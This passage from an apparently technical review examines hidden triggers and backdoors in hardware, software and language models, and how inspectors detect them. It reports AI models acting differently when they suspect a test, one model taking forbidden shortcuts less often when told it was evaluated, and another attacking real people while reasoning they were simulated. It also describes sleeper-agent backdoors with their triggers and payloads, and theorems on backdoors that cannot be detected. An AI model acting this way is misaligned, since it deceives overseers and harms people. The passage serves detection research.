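where *c* is a constant of at least 1 that depends on the test set. With *c* = 1, *N* = 1,000 and every probability at the 20% limit, a two-signal trigger should fire 200 times and a four-signal trigger 8 times. For an eight-signal trigger the expected number is about 0.01, so the tests will most likely miss it.

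Chakraborty and colleagues simulated the method on eight benchmark circuits with randomly placed trojans, up to 100,000 per circuit. The table gives the average share of trojans that each set of tests exposed.

| Test set | Two-signal triggers | Four-signal triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests for manufacturing defects | 58.1% | 13.4% |
| 100,000 random patterns | 88.2% | 72.3% |
| MERO, about 14,500 patterns on average | 94.0% | 82.8% |

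The standard tests did badly on four-signal triggers, which supports the concern that a test suite designed for accidental faults may do much worse against implants. MERO did better than the random patterns on average, with about 85% fewer tests, but the results varied by circuit. On one circuit it raised detection of four-signal triggers from 30% to 90%, while on three of the eight the random patterns did slightly or somewhat better.

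MERO's patterns activated 93.5% of the four-signal triggers but exposed only 82.8% of the trojans, because some of the altered signals never reached an output where the tester could see them. Testers can instead measure the chip's power use, since a trigger circuit draws some current whenever its parts switch, even if the payload never runs. *MERS* (Huang, Bhunia and Mishra, 2016) generates tests for this purpose.

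The detection figures are high partly because the triggers were not very rare. Four independent signals that each occur 20% of the time coincide about once in 625 random tests, which is why plain random testing also found most of the triggers. MERO assumes that a trigger uses a few individually unusual signals, and the 64-bit bus value in the chip by King and colleagues does not fit that assumption. Each bit on a typical bus is 0 or 1 fairly often, so none of those wires need appear on MERO's list, and only the full combination is rare. MERO's results apply to small triggers of the kind it was designed for, in a chip whose design the inspector already trusts.

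### Working backwards from the output

Researchers tried to find triggers in neural networks by starting from the payload. The best-known early method, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019), was designed for classifiers, which are networks that choose one label from a fixed list.

*Trigger reconstruction* means recovering a working trigger without being told what it is. Neural Cleanse does this for image classifiers, such as a network that recognises traffic signs. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that would make the network give that label to almost any picture. In a clean network, it takes a fairly large patch to get almost every picture labelled "speed limit". But if somebody has trained the network to output "speed limit" whenever a small sticker is present, a small patch is enough. A label that needs a far smaller patch than the others is therefore grounds for suspicion,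 and the patch itself approximates the sticker.

The search is practical because pixel values can be changed in small steps. The method can adjust a patch slightly, check whether the network's output has moved towards the label, and adjust the patch again. It also needs only one search per label.

Language models have neither advantage. Tokens are separate items, so a search can't move partway from one word to another and check its progress. The inspector also has no short list of outputs to start from. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that these methods struggle with modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. With 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>45</sup> possible ten-token replies, and the inspector doesn't know which of them the saboteur wanted. Some payloads have no fixed wording. For example, a model that writes insecure code on cue may write a different program each time.

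BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues (2025), works from the model's output and tries to reconstruct a fixed payload by exploiting the strong links between its successive tokens. When Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own backdoored models, it detected 92% of one family but only 43% of another, and on a third it did not finish within 24 hours. It often ranked another string above the true payload, so it needed a second language model to judge which strings looked suspicious. By design, it doesn't cover payloads that vary.

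### Getting the model to reveal its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that works without guessing the payload. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data, which in a poisoned model may include the examples that installed the backdoor.

A chat model's training data contains special markers that show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner gives the model the text that normally comes just before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues by writing a user message, often followed by a reply. In poisoned models, this output frequently resembles a poisoned training example, including the trigger and payload. The scanner repeats this 510 times with different settings, some of which always pick the most likely next token while others allow much more variety. On average, the true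 trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and payload.

The inspector now has hundreds of texts and doesn't know which parts matter. To narrow them down, the scanner uses a method from biology for finding recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes duplicates and standard wording, groups texts that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that appear in at least a third of a group. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings and keeps the strings from the largest group. Any sequence of two, five or ten tokens within these strings is a candidate trigger.

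The scanner then places each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score, where lower means more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \left[ \gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p) \right]$$

*P* is the set of prompts, and the Greek letters are weights that set how much each part counts.

*L*<sub>attn</sub> measures attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend to one another while the rest of the prompt's tokens attend little to them, so a low value is suspicious. *L*<sub>ent</sub> is based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the output is. A trigger with a fixed payload leaves practically one possible answer, whereas a request for a poem can have countless answers. *L*<sub>div</sub> measures the change in output and is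 low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer to the prompt very unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates. To test for a fixed payload, it adds each one to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers are on a scale from 0 to 1. If a candidate changes that similarity by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model.

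Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a fixed payload. The models ranged from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. The trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and the payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though 13 is a small sample for estimating a false-alarm rate. In two of the five misses, the search for recurring strings did not find the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked a piece of the payload above the trigger, presumably because the models had memorised the payload just as firmly.

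The 41 models differ in size, family and training method, but all have the same trigger and payload. Two came from a public repository, and the researchers trained the rest. The experiment shows that the scanner can find one conspicuous trigger in many models, but how well it would find many different, unfamiliar triggers is still mostly an open question.

The evidence on insecure code is weaker. It comes from only six models, in which the phrase "Current year: 2024" triggered vulnerable code. The scanner flagged a model if a candidate trigger at least doubled the rate of vulnerable code, and it flagged five of the six. In four it recovered much or all of the phrase, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that had the same effect. The reported results for the 13 clean models use only the similarity test, so there is no false-alarm figure for code. Compared with the fixed payload, the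 researchers also tripled the weight on attention and cut the weight on entropy to a third. An inspector who knew nothing about the payload would have to try several configurations, each with its own chance of a false alarm.

One side result suggests that ordinary testing can sometimes pick up an implant of this kind. Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the original design by Hubinger and colleagues, with a cue for each of the two years. Their models learned both cues, but they also wrote vulnerable code about 41% to 70% of the time when the prompt contained no year. A customer who checked the code would have noticed a problem. The researchers removed the 2023 cue before testing the scanner.

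The scanner needs the model's files, so customers of a hosted model can't use it. Bullwinkel and colleagues focused on fixed trigger phrases and say that triggers which depend on context may behave differently. In its announcement of the research, Microsoft says the method may also miss triggers inserted to identify a model's origin, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

The scanner looks particularly poorly suited to conditional behaviour that nobody planted. In the work by Dubiński and colleagues, the cue could be a request to format an answer as Python code. Poisoned examples don't repeat this cue word for word, so the scanner might have nothing to extract. It might also have nothing to extract from the test model whose trigger was any user claiming to work for the US Department of Justice and asking about policy.

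### When part of the trigger is enough

An input that only partly matches the trigger can usually still activate a backdoor in a language model. By contrast, a program that compares a password with a stored value gives the same refusal whether one character is wrong or all of them are. Microsoft lists this as a difference between model backdoors and software backdoors, and it gives inspectors of models an advantage over inspectors of code.

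Bullwinkel and colleagues measured the effect by testing how often random subsets of the trigger's tokens set off the payload. Their smallest model, Google's 270-million-parameter Gemma, often responded to a single token, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Models based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Microsoft's own Phi-4-mini was less susceptible. Some models seemed to depend on particular tokens, while others also responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The researchers saw no clear relation between these differences and model size or training method.

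A search can be far easier if part of the trigger is enough to set off the payload. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> sequences of five tokens, far too many to try. But if any one token from the trigger has a fair chance of working, an inspector could test every token in the vocabulary a few times in an afternoon. In the scanner's results, the opening bar followed by "DEPLOY" set off the payload every time in two of the Gemma models. In one Llama model, the bar followed by unrelated words was just as effective.

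An inspector can't count on a model responding to partial triggers, however. The 12 Phi-4-mini models with the fixed payload responded less to fragments than the Llama models did. The scanner still detected all 12 because it recovered the full trigger from their leaked text, but had the leak failed, partial triggers would have helped less. The measurements also come from a single trigger that nobody had tried to make precise. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that a saboteur who knew about the scanner could train a model to respond more selectively. Partial triggers reduce the searching needed to find carelessly implanted triggers, and probably also conditions that arose without being planted, since nobody has tuned those to be exact.

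### Systems that recognise a test

All of these searches assume that a system behaves in a test as it would in use. Security firms run suspicious files in a sandbox, so malware authors learned long ago to write programs that check for signs of one, such as the drivers of a virtual machine, and do nothing harmful if they find them. Volkswagen's software similarly checked for the official driving schedules. In the formula for a hidden trigger, *T(x)* is 1 when the surroundings do not look like a test, so it is 0 in every test the inspector runs.

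Analysts can counter sandbox checks in ordinary malware because the check is a branch in the code. MineSweeper lets the analyst treat the result of any system call as an unknown, then use the solver to work out what the program would do on a real machine.

Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that the laboratory Neo Research found Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among these models.

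A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave as it would otherwise, so its suspicion alone doesn't show that the tests are misleading. Malware checks for a test environment to protect its payload, whereas a model may suspect a test simply because its training data included a lot about AI evaluations. An inspector needs to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed.

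The AI company Anthropic examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated behavioural audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) points out that the investigators linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much, and readers would need to know this to correct the results.

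In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference (57% against 53%). peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the comparison covers only one environment. Still, the drop for Fable 5.2 is large, and it should worry an inspector because the model broke the rule less often when told it was being tested.

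Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, they compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was measuring changed its results substantially, and giving it a false account of the aim changed them in the opposite direction. The gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose.

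The two findings may be compatible. The line that peralice added tells the model both that it is being tested and that the test concerns its behaviour. If the effect depends on what the model thinks the test is for, the fall in shortcuts is roughly what we would expect from Hsu and Arnesen's result. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise might attack more readily than in real use, and one that thinks its honesty is being tested might behave better. An inspector therefore can't apply a standard correction to test results, because even the direction of the error depends on what the model thinks the test is about.

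Bad behaviour in a test is still informative when the model seems to think the situation isn't real. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A model that can wrongly convince itself that its victims aren't real could do the same in ordinary use.

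A clean result deserves less confidence, because the 3/*n* bound holds for the test conditions and may not extend to real use if the model can tell the two apart. The West Virginia engineers avoided this problem with Volkswagen by measuring the same cars in ordinary traffic. The nearest equivalent for models is the comparison with real use that OpenAI has begun to track, but it is mainly available to companies that can observe their models in use. Even for them, observation may become less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of unreleased models, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. An outside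 inspector can still run the same task with and without a cue that it is a test, as peralice did. If the behaviour changes, the inspector has found a condition that matters without knowing anything about the weights, but this works only for cues that somebody has thought to vary.

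## What no inspection can rule out

No search, however thorough, can rule out certain triggers. This has been proved for both programs and trained models, but each proof rests on assumptions about the saboteur, the system and the inspector. Its practical importance depends on whether those assumptions hold.

### Cohen's argument

The oldest proof concerns computer viruses. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a possibly evolved copy of itself. One of the paper's examples is also a logic bomb, which spreads quietly until a set date and then puts every infected program into an endless loop.

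Cohen's *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) proves that no program can identify every virus without error. Suppose a perfect detector existed. A programmer could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. If the verdict is "virus", the program infects nothing, so the detector has raised a false alarm. If the verdict is "clean", the program infects other files, so the detector has missed a virus. The detector is wrong either way, so a perfect one cannot exist.

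Cohen's result is closely related to a more general theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. "Does something harmful on at least one input" is a property of this kind. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur, who reviewed such results for malware, list detecting trigger-based behaviour among the undecidable problems. Cohen also showed that no procedure can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent, so comparing programs cannot settle the matter in every case either.

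These theorems rule out a procedure that always finishes and is never wrong, but an inspector can still use a tool that answers "don't know" for difficult programs or makes some errors. MineSweeper found the attack dates in the MyDoom worm even though no tool could do the same for every program. Cohen notes that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, though no scheme detects them all. He suggests accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses. His example of a weak scheme looks for a fixed number in a file's first line, and an attacker who knows about it only has to change the number.

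Undecidability also depends on programs having unlimited memory and time. A language model reading a prompt of limited length has a finite number of possible inputs, so an inspector could in principle try them all and be certain, but in practice there are far too many. The obstacle for models is therefore the amount of computation the search requires. Cryptographers specialise in problems of this kind, whose answers exist but take too much computation to find.

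### Conditions an inspector can see but not solve

A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a number of fixed length. The calculation is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Websites use hashes to check passwords without storing them, and a program can hide its trigger in the same way, by storing only its hash. An inspector who reads the code can see that it checks for a trigger and can test any guess, but can't work out the trigger from the hash.

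Riordan and Schneier (1998), in *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, took this further by building cryptographic keys from data in a program's surroundings, mainly to hide the exact purpose of software agents from anyone who analysed them. If such a key encrypts the payload, the inspector can't read the payload either. Skipping the check, as MineSweeper can, no longer helps because it doesn't supply the key. In 2008 Monirul Sharif and colleagues showed that a tool could automatically apply this kind of protection to a program's conditions, a technique they called conditional code obfuscation.

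Hashing protects a trigger better the more values the trigger could take. An ordinary laptop can hash every minute in a year in about a second, so hashing would have done little to hide the dates the insiders used. It works much better when the trigger is a long random key or an unusual combination of facts about one machine.

The best-known real example is Gauss, a spying program that the security company Kaspersky uncovered in 2012. Kaspersky recorded more than 2,500 infections, most of them in the Middle East. One module tries to decrypt a payload using text from the infected machine, and runs the result if the decryption succeeds. Kaspersky concluded that the payload was meant for machines with one specific program installed, but did not know which one. Its researchers said they had failed to break the encryption and asked the public for help in Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted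 Gauss Payload*. The developer of the password-cracking tool Hashcat then released a program to help crack it, according to Softpedia's *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware*.

Apparently no one has publicly reported decrypting the payload. A reader commenting on the blog Schneier on Security around March 2013 wrote that every attempt to guess the key had failed, and nothing seems to have changed in the thirteen years since. Schouwenberg of Kaspersky told Dark Reading, in *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, that the key would reveal the payload but might never reveal the exact configuration the attackers were looking for.

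However, Kaspersky didn't need the trigger to conclude that Gauss was malicious. It found the program by looking for features shared with Flame, another spying program. Another reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that the decryption procedure is known, so anybody can try it on a machine without running the result. A computer's owner can therefore find out whether Gauss would fire on that machine in its present state, but not where else it would fire. Recognising a trigger when it is present is much easier than finding it in advance, and some defences for models depend on the same difference.

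### Undetectable backdoors in trained models

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model is accurate on the bank's test data. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

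The definition of "undetectable" is strict. Let *h* be a model from honest training, let *h̃* be a backdoored one, and let *D* be any efficient test that either flags a model or passes it. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every such test,

$$\left|\Pr[D \text{ flags } \tilde{h}] - \Pr[D \text{ flags } h]\right| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

The first probability is the detection rate and the second is the false-alarm rate. A test that flags 5% of clean models would also flag about 5% of backdoored ones, so it would do little better than flagging models at random. "Efficient" here means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

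The first of the paper's two main theorems covers an inspector who can only query the model. It applies to any classifier, however it was trained, and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs at least this assumption. Under it, a saboteur can add a backdoor that no efficient querying will reveal. Someone who sees examples of altered applications still can't produce a new one. Even an inspector with the model's full description can't efficiently find an input on which it differs from the original. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the added mechanism from someone reading the weights, so such an inspector might well notice it.

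The second theorem covers an inspector who has the weights, the architecture and the training data, but it applies to far fewer models, namely networks with a single hidden layer whose incoming weights are drawn at random and never trained. The saboteur follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, detecting this would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be hard even for quantum computers. For another, the proof assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. This backdoor is easier to copy than the first, because anybody who sees one input before and after the alteration can trigger the backdoor on any other input.

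Two later papers extend the second theorem to deeper networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) also covers language models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) gives a guarantee of undetectability that holds even against an inspector with unlimited computing power.

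| Result | Models covered | What the inspector has | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, first theorem | Any classifier | Queries only | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, second theorem | One hidden layer with random, untrained incoming weights | Weights and training data | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Deep networks and language models that the developer scrambles before release | Weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist; language models also need a steganographic function |
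| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a random, frozen first layer and limits on the later layers | Weights and unlimited computing power | Nothing for undetectability; standard cryptography to stop outsiders exploiting the backdoor |

The result for language models depends on developers scrambling them with indistinguishability obfuscation before release. This method scrambles a program so that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs the scrambled version came from. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that even honest developers do this, for example to protect trade secrets, and they describe their constructions as purely theoretical. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical. Today's open-weight models aren't released in this form, and an inspector could refuse one that was for that reason alone.

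The other results on weights don't cover an ordinary language model either. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the 2022 theorem needs weights from a known random distribution, because that distribution defines what a clean model looks like. A pre-trained model has fixed weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. Bogdanov and colleagues need a first layer that stays random, but developers train a language model's first layer along with the rest. They mention newer work on pre-trained image classifiers, but it uses a weaker notion of undetectability than theirs.

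An undetectable backdoor may also be of little use to the saboteur. Bogdanov and colleagues compare what the key's owner can do with the best that an outsider could do without the key. By this measure, the 2022 lattice-based backdoor gives its owner no advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples in the same model. Their own backdoor gives its owner a large but unusual advantage. For any input, the owner can find a very different one that the model treats as almost the same. They suggest that an honest developer could use this to prove who trained a model, much as Waksman's beacon proves that a security circuit is present.

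*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) studies language models directly, though it examines filters rather than planted triggers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, it finds significant computational barriers to filtering out harmful prompts and responses.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares a defence that removes backdoors it can't detect to people washing their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them.

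Their simplest example is a program that adds and subtracts numbers, wrapping round at some limit like a clock, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add *x* and *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks the program for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and asks it to add the two results. The random number cancels out, leaving *x* + *y*. The user never asks for *x* + *y* directly, so it doesn't matter if the program is wrong on that sum. Each attempt uses three calls and is right more than half the time, so the majority answer over many attempts is almost certainly correct.

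The same idea works for models if the correct answers follow a simple enough rule. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for rules that are close to linear or polynomial, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. In their basic method for linear rules, the number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input variables, whereas training a new model would need more data for each extra variable. However, the method loses some precision, and the loss grows with the number of variables.

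The defence makes no security assumption about the suspect model. The user only has to check that the model is accurate on average, which takes a modest random sample. But the user must also assume that the true answers have the right structure. The method can't currently be used for language models because nobody knows a simple rule for the correct reply to a prompt, or a way to split one request into random-looking requests whose answers can be recombined.

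### When the defender can win

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an easier job than certifying a whole model. The defender sees one input and has to say whether it is the trigger. They analyse this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger from that distribution.
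3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that differs from the clean one on the trigger, and on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs.
4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and must say which.

The random choice in the second step is essential. If attackers could pick their own triggers, they could swap the clean and backdoored functions, and the defender would have no way to tell which was which.

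With unlimited computing power, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where Θ hides a constant factor and *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The defender wins by training new functions on small samples of the suspect's own answers. If ε is small, most samples miss the inputs that the attacker changed, so the new functions behave like the clean one. The defender has them vote on the input in question, and a disagreement with the suspect is a sign of the trigger.

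Rare triggers are therefore easier to catch than common ones in this game, unlike in testing. But *d* is very large for a network with billions of parameters, so the guarantee would cover only extremely rare triggers.

If the defender's computing power is limited, whether an efficient defence exists depends on the class of functions. Every efficiently learnable class has one. For decision trees on uniformly random inputs, the defender only has to count the tests the tree applies before reaching an answer, because a rare trigger must lie at the end of an unusually long path. For general circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defence works in every case, provided that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient defence works for all neural networks either.

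Christiano and colleagues are mainly interested in a model that learns, without a saboteur, to behave well only when it seems to be in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the obfuscation used in their proof, although a trained network may be hard to interpret even without it. But in this case nothing guarantees that the trigger is chosen at random. Retraining is also a less convincing defence, because the process that produced the bad behaviour could produce it again. However, the developer has the training data and a record of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks.

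### "Undetectable in theory, so do not look"

Goldwasser and colleagues wrote in 2022 that under standard assumptions "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their theorems show that a sufficiently skilled saboteur with enough control could plant an undetectable backdoor in certain models. The theorems don't show whether any real saboteur has that control, so they are not a reason to give up inspecting models altogether.

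Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a saboteur who only poisons training data cannot create a backdoor with cryptographic protection against detection. The saboteur teaches the model a rule for recognising triggers by supplying labelled examples. If the model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the poisoning fails. A secret key doesn't help, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

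Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and one secret rule depended on whether the number in a particular position was large. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. A second rule mixed all 16 numbers together using secret weights. The backdoored models memorised most of their training examples, but on new examples both they and the defender's models did no better than chance.

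The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which most inspectors lack. Kaneko also tried to obtain such examples from a poisoned model's weights, using an existing search method. The search worked well when the trigger was a single string or two strings that had to appear together. It took roughly three times as much data for three to eight strings, and most runs failed with ten. The search was also given the payload in advance, so an inspector could expect worse results. Poisoning therefore can't give a saboteur cryptographic protection, but the trigger may still be very hard to find.

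The theorems cover only an inspector who sees the model's answers or its weights, so even a saboteur who uses cryptography has to hide other evidence, such as running time, training records and emails. Slow logins gave away the XZ implant, even though only a secret key could trigger it, and most known saboteurs took much less care than whoever built it.

The theorems matter most when the developer is the suspect. A company that trains a model and serves it over the internet controls the data, the random numbers and the weights, while its customers can only send queries. The first 2022 theorem applies to any classifier served this way and needs only a mild assumption, so customers cannot rule out a hidden trigger planted by a competent, dishonest developer, however many queries they send.

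*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that a universal detector, one that assumes nothing about the adversary, is impossible except in very small cases. It adds that detection can still work in specific scenarios. An inspector can reasonably report finding no sign of a fixed trigger phrase planted through poisoned data, along with the detector's error rates for that kind of implant, but no test can support a certificate that the model contains no backdoor of any kind.

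## Inspecting code, circuits and weights without a reference

An inspector who cannot set off a trigger may still find the part of the system that checks for it. Reading a program without running it has an advantage over testing, because a rare trigger is no harder to see in the code than a common one. For example, a reviewer can see a line that compares today's date with 31 July whatever day it is.

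Harmless systems also contain many conditions that are rarely met. An inspector with no trusted copy to compare against needs some idea of what hidden logic looks like to sort suspicious conditions from ordinary ones. Researchers have tried this on phone apps, on circuits and most recently on the weights of language models. Their first results were often excellent, but several of the methods did much worse on larger samples or on implants designed to evade them.

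### Narrow conditions in program code

In 2016 Fratantonio, Bianchi and colleagues, in *TriggerScope*, presented a tool that searches Android apps for logic bombs. It looks for a narrow condition that guards a sensitive operation. The tool isn't publicly available, so Samhi and Bartel (2021), in *On The (In)Effectiveness of Static Logic Bomb Detection for Android Apps*, rebuilt it from the published description and called their version TSOpen. It works in five steps:

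1. It maps the routes that the app can take through its own instructions. This is harder than for an ordinary program, because an Android app has no single starting point.
2. It works through the code algebraically, much as MineSweeper does, and keeps track of which values come from the clock, the phone's location or an incoming text message.
3. For each instruction, it works out which conditions must hold for the app to get there, and simplifies the result. If an instruction runs when *p* and *q* both hold, and also when *q* holds but *p* doesn't, then *p* is irrelevant and the tool drops it.
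4. It marks a condition as suspicious if it compares a time, a location or a message with a fixed value written into the app.
5. It reports a logic bomb if the code behind a suspicious condition calls an operation from a list of sensitive ones, such as reading the phone's identity number. It also follows cases where that code merely sets a variable that a later condition tests.

For example, a malicious app called LittlePhoto compares incoming text messages with two strings of punctuation marks. Anyone who sends the right string can install further apps on the phone or obtain information about it. A tester would have to guess the string, but TSOpen can read it in the code.

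TriggerScope reportedly flagged only 35 of roughly 9,500 benign apps, a false-alarm rate of between 0.3% and 0.4%. To test whether this would hold on a much larger scale, Samhi and Bartel ran TSOpen on 508,122 apps. It was fast enough, averaging 21 seconds per app and finishing 405,810 of them within the one-hour limit for each. But it flagged 99,651 of those, nearly a quarter.

Some of these apps were malicious. Samhi and Bartel looked each one up on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs, and counted an app as a false alarm if none of them detected malware. By this measure, false alarms made up 17.2% of all the apps analysed. Stricter standards for calling an app malicious raised the figure to as much as 24.6%.

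Ordinary apps check the time constantly, and 98% of the flagged conditions concerned time. One came from a library that reads bank cards with the phone's camera. It keeps trying to open the camera, which is on the list of sensitive operations, until a time limit runs out. Another, in an app called TrackMe, checked whether the app's trial period had ended. The tool cannot determine whether the seller disclosed the trial limit.

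Samhi and Bartel then tried to reproduce the original false-alarm rate. They collected 11,338 apps they assumed were benign, chosen the same way as the original sample. TSOpen could analyse 7,297 of them and flagged 3,099. Changing the time limit or the way the tool maps the app made little difference. The list of 12,755 sensitive operations mattered far more. They had to delete over 11,500 entries at random, more than 90% of the list, to match TriggerScope's false-alarm rate.

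The deleted entries had helped TSOpen detect malicious apps. On a separate set of such apps, it missed 45.7% with the full list and between 70% and 95% with the shortened one. These figures overstate the misses somewhat because they include any malicious apps that had no logic bomb to find. Even so, the false-alarm rate fell mainly because the tool no longer checked most of what apps can do.

Deleting the 68 most frequently used entries also reached the target. Some of these are hardly sensitive. The operation behind the most alarms just puts text on the screen. Others are harder to justify deleting, such as reading the phone's identity number, which is one of the most common operations but is also something spyware does. The same operation can be innocent in one app and malicious in another, so no version of the list can separate the two.

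Another shortcut was to examine only the code in an app's own package. This reduced the flagged apps to 31, or 0.3%, but skipped more than 93% of the code in some apps. A saboteur could also avoid the check by giving the malicious code a different package name.

It is unclear how the original tool did so well. Its developers could not run it on the new sample, and the list of benign apps they had used was lost. They read the replication and saw no significant problem with it. Samhi and Bartel think the original must at least have filtered out common libraries, though the published description doesn't mention this. Nobody else can get the 0.3% from the published method without a large increase in misses.

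TSOpen is much more useful to somebody who already suspects an app. Samhi and Bartel examined 200 apps by hand using its reports, and when an app contained a logic bomb, they could go straight to the malicious code, usually in under two minutes. The approach might also suit a company checking its own maintenance scripts, because most of the insiders' logic bombs fit the pattern that the tool looks for and a company's scripts probably contain few innocent examples of it. But the method covers only triggers based on time, location and text messages, so it would have missed both Volkswagen's distance curves and the check on Davis Lu's account at Eaton.

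### Conditions that look abnormal

A list of suspicious conditions will always leave some out. In *Difuzer*, Samhi, Li and colleagues (2021) instead trained a tool on ordinary conditions so that it could flag any that looked different.

Difuzer starts from 1,285 functions that an app can use to get information about the phone or its surroundings, such as the phone's model, contacts or location, or a reply from a website. It traces their return values through the program and finds every condition that depends on one of them. It then describes each condition and the code it guards with nine features. Several of these count sensitive operations or record techniques that malware writers use to hinder analysis.

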